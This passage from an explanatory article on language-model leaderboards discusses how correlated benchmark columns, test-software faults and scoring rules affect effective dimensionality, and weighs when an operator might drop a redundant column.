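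The rankings differed even between tasks with nearly the same purpose. Kendall's tau was only 0.29 between two tasks that ask models to score the severity of software flaws, and 0.24 between two that ask which group carried out an attack. These values are imprecise because they are based on ten models. Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to scoring rules, such as whether naming a related hacking group earns partial credit.

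Test software can also make a column look distinct even when the underlying skill is not. On one benchmark, the software stopped each model at its first line break. This cut off Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning, and fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. When Berriche and colleagues applied the same testing rules to every benchmark, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of them. Such faults show up as differences between models in a count of dimensions, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that the leaderboard measures many separate skills.

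### Ability columns and other kinds of score

Nearly all the columns in these four analyses score right answers or completed tasks. None measures calibration error, gaps between groups of people, consistency or cheating. Kearns notes that the BBH tasks do not assess safety. An analysis can find only the qualities its columns measure, so finding few separate qualities in a table of ability tests is weak evidence about whether a column of another kind would be redundant.

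A simple example shows the difference a new kind of column can make. Suppose six columns all correlate at 0.71 with one another, so the first component explains 75.6% of the variance, the same share as on the Open LLM Leaderboard. An operator then adds a seventh column.

| Seventh column | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|
| None | 1.71 |
| An exact copy of an existing column | 1.69 |
| Another ability test, correlating at 0.71 with each of the six | 1.75 |
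| A cheating rate unrelated to the six | 2.23 |
| Random numbers | 2.23 |

The useful new column and the random one give the same result. An operator who sees the count rise still has to check that the new score is reliable and predicts something users care about, which is what incremental validity is for.

Some evidence suggests that safety scores add dimensions to a leaderboard. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared 160 standard benchmarks with ratings from more than 2,000 people, who judged models' replies against those of GPT-3.5. Most benchmark scores rose with the human ratings, but the ratings for safety and for prompts that try to provoke harmful or dishonest replies fell as benchmark scores rose. However, the study covered only four models, all sizes of Llama 2, and a correlation across four models can arise by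 chance.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analyzed a larger panel of 60 models and 44 tests and found eight factors. The number of factors depends on the counting rule as well as the data. On Zhu's leaderboard, one standard rule gave one factor and another gave four. Maimon and colleagues then left out each test in turn and checked how well the remaining tests could replace it. The most redundant tests included two sets of film reviews and HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings. TruthfulQA and GPQA were among the tests that added the most.

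Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that TruthfulQA and GPQA each have a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The two results are compatible because a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained. That is enough for a test to add detail to a model's profile, even though the test is a poor way to measure safety separately from ability.

### Should an operator drop a redundant column?

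One reason to drop a column is to save computation. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and an operator has to run every new model on all of them to get almost the same ranking that BBH gives. Maimon and colleagues estimated a new model's scores on all 44 tests from its scores on 12 well-chosen ones, with an average squared error of 0.095. Guessing each test's average would give an error of about 1.

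A leaderboard that averages its columns gives extra weight to any quality it measures twice, as the Open LLM Leaderboard does with BBH and MMLU-Pro. Checking whether fewer columns can reproduce the original ranking won't reveal this double counting. Sha and Zhao looked for the four columns that best reproduced the six-column ranking, and the best set included both BBH and MMLU-Pro, presumably because the original ranking had double-counted what they both measure.

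Redundant columns also make progress look broader than it is. A developer that improves a model's general ability can announce gains on six tests, even though the six contain less than two columns' worth of independent variation. Ren and colleagues' main complaint is that such a claim is more misleading when one of the columns is labeled "safety".

The first reason to keep a column is the level of its scores, which can matter to a buyer even when the ranking stays the same, as with Lunardi and colleagues' reworded questions. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate how fast the price of AI services has fallen for a given level of ability. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of three statistical methods, it roughly halved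 the part of the price fall that came from rising ability, because that estimate depends on the size of the gaps between models. Under the third method, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

A column can also serve as a minimum requirement. Suppose a hospital will consider only models that score at least 60% on a test of drug interactions, and scores on that test correlate at 0.96 with headline accuracy. If the test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting them from accuracy still leaves a typical error of 2.8 points (10 × √(1 − 0.96²)). A model with a predicted score of 62% then has about a one in four chance of falling below the requirement. The hospital needs the actual score for any model predicted to be close to 60%, even if the column is redundant for ranking.

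The last reason is that a correlation found in one panel of models can break when a new training method produces models that don't fit it. Hesse and colleagues' A1 recipe appeared to do this for image classifiers, although testing faults may explain part of the result. Keeping two near-duplicate tests can also expose a model that has memorised one of them, because the model will score unexpectedly low on the other. An operator who has deleted the second column won't see either problem. Maimon and colleagues' method of estimating 44 scores from 12 failed noticeably for one of the 20 models they tried, and they could tell only because they had the full set of scores.

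Most problems that seem to justify dropping a column can be fixed by changing how the leaderboard uses it. A leaderboard can stop double counting without hiding any scores by leaving a redundant column out of the average, or by giving two near duplicates one share of the weight between them. Printing the column's correlation with accuracy beside it makes it harder to present one gain as several.

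Cost is the exception, but an operator can reduce it by running a sample of the questions. A score from 500 randomly chosen questions has a margin of error of about four points. That is precise enough to notice that a model has departed far from the usual pattern, but not to decide whether it meets a strict requirement. Deleting the column makes sense when the test is expensive, nobody relies on the score itself, and another test would give the same warning. Sha and Zhao advise operators to recalculate the effective dimensionality every quarter as new models arrive, and an operator who has deleted a column can no longer include it in that check.
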